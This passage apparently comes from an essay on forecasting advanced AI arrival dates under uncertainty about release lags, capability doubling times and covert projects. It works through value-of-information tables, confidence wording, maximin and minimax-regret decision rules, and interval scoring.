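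The comparison depends on whose estimates are used. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. Six doublings would then take 24 or 27 months, so the nine-month range for the lag would be three times as large as their disagreement. The threshold is also uncertain. If it were eight doublings away instead of six, a four-month doubling time would move the date by eight months, almost as much as the range of lags.

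The range in the last row of the table is too wide to be useful. Reaching either end requires every input to take its most extreme value at once, so it would be misleading to treat either as a normal case. But the combination at the top is more likely than it would be if the inputs were unrelated. A company that pulled well ahead would be freer to delay its releases, so a short doubling time and a long lag could easily occur together.

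The forecaster can learn more from the tipping point. Without an unseen project, it becomes more likely than not that somebody will have the system within 18 months once the lag passes six months. If an unseen project might exist, a shorter lag is enough:

| Release lag | Chance of an unseen project that would bring the total to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% |
| 2 months | 28% |
| 4 months | 16% |
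| 5 months | 9% |
| 6 months | None needed |

Someone who believes that companies now release models within a month or two would have to consider a successful covert project quite likely for their forecast to reach 50%. If they believe the lag is five months, a modest probability of such a project would be enough. With a doubling time of three months (about 91 days), even a public announcement within 18 months becomes as likely as not. METR's figure of 89 days is just below that threshold.

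### Which input is most worth learning

To rank the inputs, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to their possible values. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a lag of one month, 50% to four months and 20% to ten. For the doubling time, she gives 20% to 89 days, 70% to four months and 10% to 196 days. She still gives the unseen project a 10% chance of existing.

Her standard deviation of 8 months already included some doubt about the doubling time. She now treats that doubt separately, so she has to reduce the standard deviation to about 6 months to avoid counting it twice. Averaging over every combination gives a 49% chance that somebody will have the system within 18 months.

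She can then work out how her forecast would change if she learned one input alone. The last three columns of the table show how much a government would save on average by learning that input before deciding whether to take a precaution. The precaution costs 3, 5 or 7 units, depending on the column, and prevents a loss of 10 units if the system arrives within 18 months.

| Input | Forecast after learning it | Average move | Cost 3 | Cost 5 | Cost 7 |
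|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag (1, 4 or 10 months) | 33%, 47% or 75% | 10 points | 0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Doubling time (89 days, 4 months or 196 days) | 78%, 46% or 11% | 12 points | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Unseen project (exists or doesn't) | 100% or 43% | 10 points | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The three inputs would move the forecast by similar amounts, but they aren't equally useful for deciding whether to take the precaution. If the precaution costs 3 units, the government should take it whenever the probability is above 30%. Learning the lag can't change that decision, because the forecast would stay at 33% or higher. Only learning that the doubling time is 196 days would change it. If the precaution costs 7 units, the most useful discovery is that a covert project exists, because that would make the precaution clearly worthwhile. A forecaster who ranks secrets only by how much they would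 move her probability can therefore investigate one that is less useful for the decision.

She also has to consider how hard each fact is to get. A company could disclose its release lag tomorrow, while a search for covert projects might go on for years without establishing whether any exist. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that leading AI companies publish information about trends in the automation of their research, and that Congress pass a transparency law. These measures would help her estimate the lag and the recent rate of progress, but people running a covert project would presumably ignore them.

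New evidence may also answer a slightly different question from the forecaster's. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* reports a discovery by Unemployment Labs, an independent research group. Developers give a model's numerical weights random starting values, which carry a pattern that depends partly on the type of chip. Traces of the pattern survive training. The researchers examined six models from four Chinese companies and found patterns that matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

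The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with a success rate as low as 88%. The researchers estimated that five of the training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total, or roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 2% of the median estimate of China's stock. The traces don't show whether the chips were in China or in a foreign data centre, or whether the companies used the same chips for the rest of the training. The findings are therefore much more useful for forecasting the quality of Chinese models, since they show that the developers have access to the newest hardware, than for estimating how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

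### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have a standard way of separating what analysts think will happen from how good their evidence is. A 2015 directive on analytic standards defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20–45%, "roughly even chance" as 45–55%, and "likely" as 55–80%. Confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, including the quality of the sources and the reasoning. Analysts may not put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" could sound like a prediction that there won't be one.

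Following that standard, the forecaster might write: "A company is unlikely to announce such a system within 18 months. There is a roughly even chance that somebody will have one by then. We have low confidence in the second judgement because we can't observe release lags or rule out covert projects."

Low confidence means that a probability has low resilience, so it could change a lot with new evidence. It isn't a reason to move the probability towards 50%. If a forecaster has very little evidence about an event that would be extraordinary, 2% can still be her best estimate.

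Words such as "low" and "moderate" don't show how much the forecast could change, or what would change it. In the example, learning all three inputs would move the 49% forecast by an average of 27 points. Publishing that figure with the table of inputs would be much more informative than giving a confidence level. Readers would also see that part of the instability comes from the doubling time, which has little to do with secrecy, whereas the statement above attributes the instability only to hidden facts.

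### Choosing an action from a range

Some forecasters won't assign probabilities to different lags or to the existence of covert projects. They can still give a government the range of 27% to 72%, but the government will need a rule for acting on it. For example, a precaution that costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 10 breaks even at a probability of 50%, which falls inside the range, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to take the precaution.

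*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst result is the least bad. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 2.7 units at the bottom of the range and 7.2 at the top. If it takes the precaution, the loss is 5 units either way, so the precaution is the maximin choice.

*Minimax regret* compares each action with the best one the government could have chosen had it known the true probability. If the probability is 72%, doing nothing is 2.2 units worse than taking the precaution. If it is 27%, taking the precaution is 2.3 units worse than doing nothing. Under this rule, the government chooses the action with the smaller maximum regret, which is doing nothing by a narrow margin.

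The government should be wary of such a close result. If the top of the range were 74% instead of 72%, minimax regret would recommend the precaution as well. The rule doesn't require weighing the probabilities inside the range, but its answer depends heavily on the two ends, which are often the least certain numbers in the analysis.

A cheaper option can make the choice easier. Suppose the government could spend 1 unit on preparations that would prevent 4 of the 10 units of loss:

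| Action | Expected loss at 27% | Expected loss at 72% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Full precaution | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Cheap preparations | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The preparations are now clearly the best choice under minimax regret. Maximin still leads to the full precaution, because it is based only on the worst case and 5.0 is slightly less than 5.3.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues use similar reasoning without the arithmetic. Among other conditions, they want a policy to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely. They also want policies that won't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. One area they cover is technology for verifying international agreements, which takes years to develop.

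Officials sometimes use an informal worst-case rule. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume this (Washington Times, 2025).

Assuming that more exists than the visible evidence shows can be a reasonable precaution, especially where a mistake could not be undone. American commanders in Korea would have done better to assume that China had more soldiers than they could see. But the assumption sets no limit on what might be hidden, and no evidence could count against it.

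In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that fear of losing to China makes people overreact to selective evidence of Chinese strengths, including possible secret ones. Some supporters of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI, say the US can do it only within the limits of its lead over China. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

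Putting a number on the hidden advantage would make the argument easier to settle. If public evidence puts Chinese models six and a half months behind US models, and officials allow for a hidden Chinese advantage of up to three months, the US has at least three and a half months to spare. Someone who thinks three months is too low can say what the figure should be and why. If officials set no limit on the hidden advantage, no lead is large enough, so there is no point in measuring it.

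### Whether a range can be wrong

Critics of ranges say they let forecasters avoid being wrong. A forecaster who gives a probability of between 27% and 72% can claim to have been right whatever happens, and a range from zero to 100% is safe but useless. Kokotajlo and colleagues had a related worry about vague claims, so they were as concrete and quantitative as they could be, accepting that this meant depicting only one of many possible futures.

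A single story gives readers more to check because it can contain dozens of dates and quantities, but if one turns out wrong, it can be hard to tell how much of the rest to discard. A range tied to specific inputs is harder to check today, but it shows how the forecast would change if an input were different.

When the range is for a date or a quantity, organisers can penalise vagueness directly. For an 80% interval, a common scoring rule adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. In the worked example, the forecaster's 80% interval for the announcement is about 14 to 34 months. A more timid forecaster might say 1 to 60. If the announcement comes after 30 months, the first forecaster scores 20 and the timid one scores 59. The wider interval scores better only if the outcome falls well outside the narrower one. If the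 announcement comes after 40 months, for example, the first forecaster scores 80 and the timid one still scores 59.

A range of probabilities is harder to score if the forecaster publishes nothing else, because nobody can tell from one event whether its probability was 27% or 72%. She can mostly fix this by also giving her single probability of 49%, which organisers can score like anyone else's, and by saying which inputs lead to which numbers. If a company later reveals that its release lag was ten months, the relevant forecast, leaving aside covert projects, was 69%. Over many such questions, people can check whether the events she put at about 69% happened about 69% of the time.

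The limits on the inputs can also be wrong, so the forecaster should write them down before any of the secrets come out. If she had said no lag would exceed ten months, and a company then disclosed a lag of 14 months, she couldn't fairly claim to have allowed for it. With that lag, the forecast in the example would have been 84%, well above the top of the range she published.
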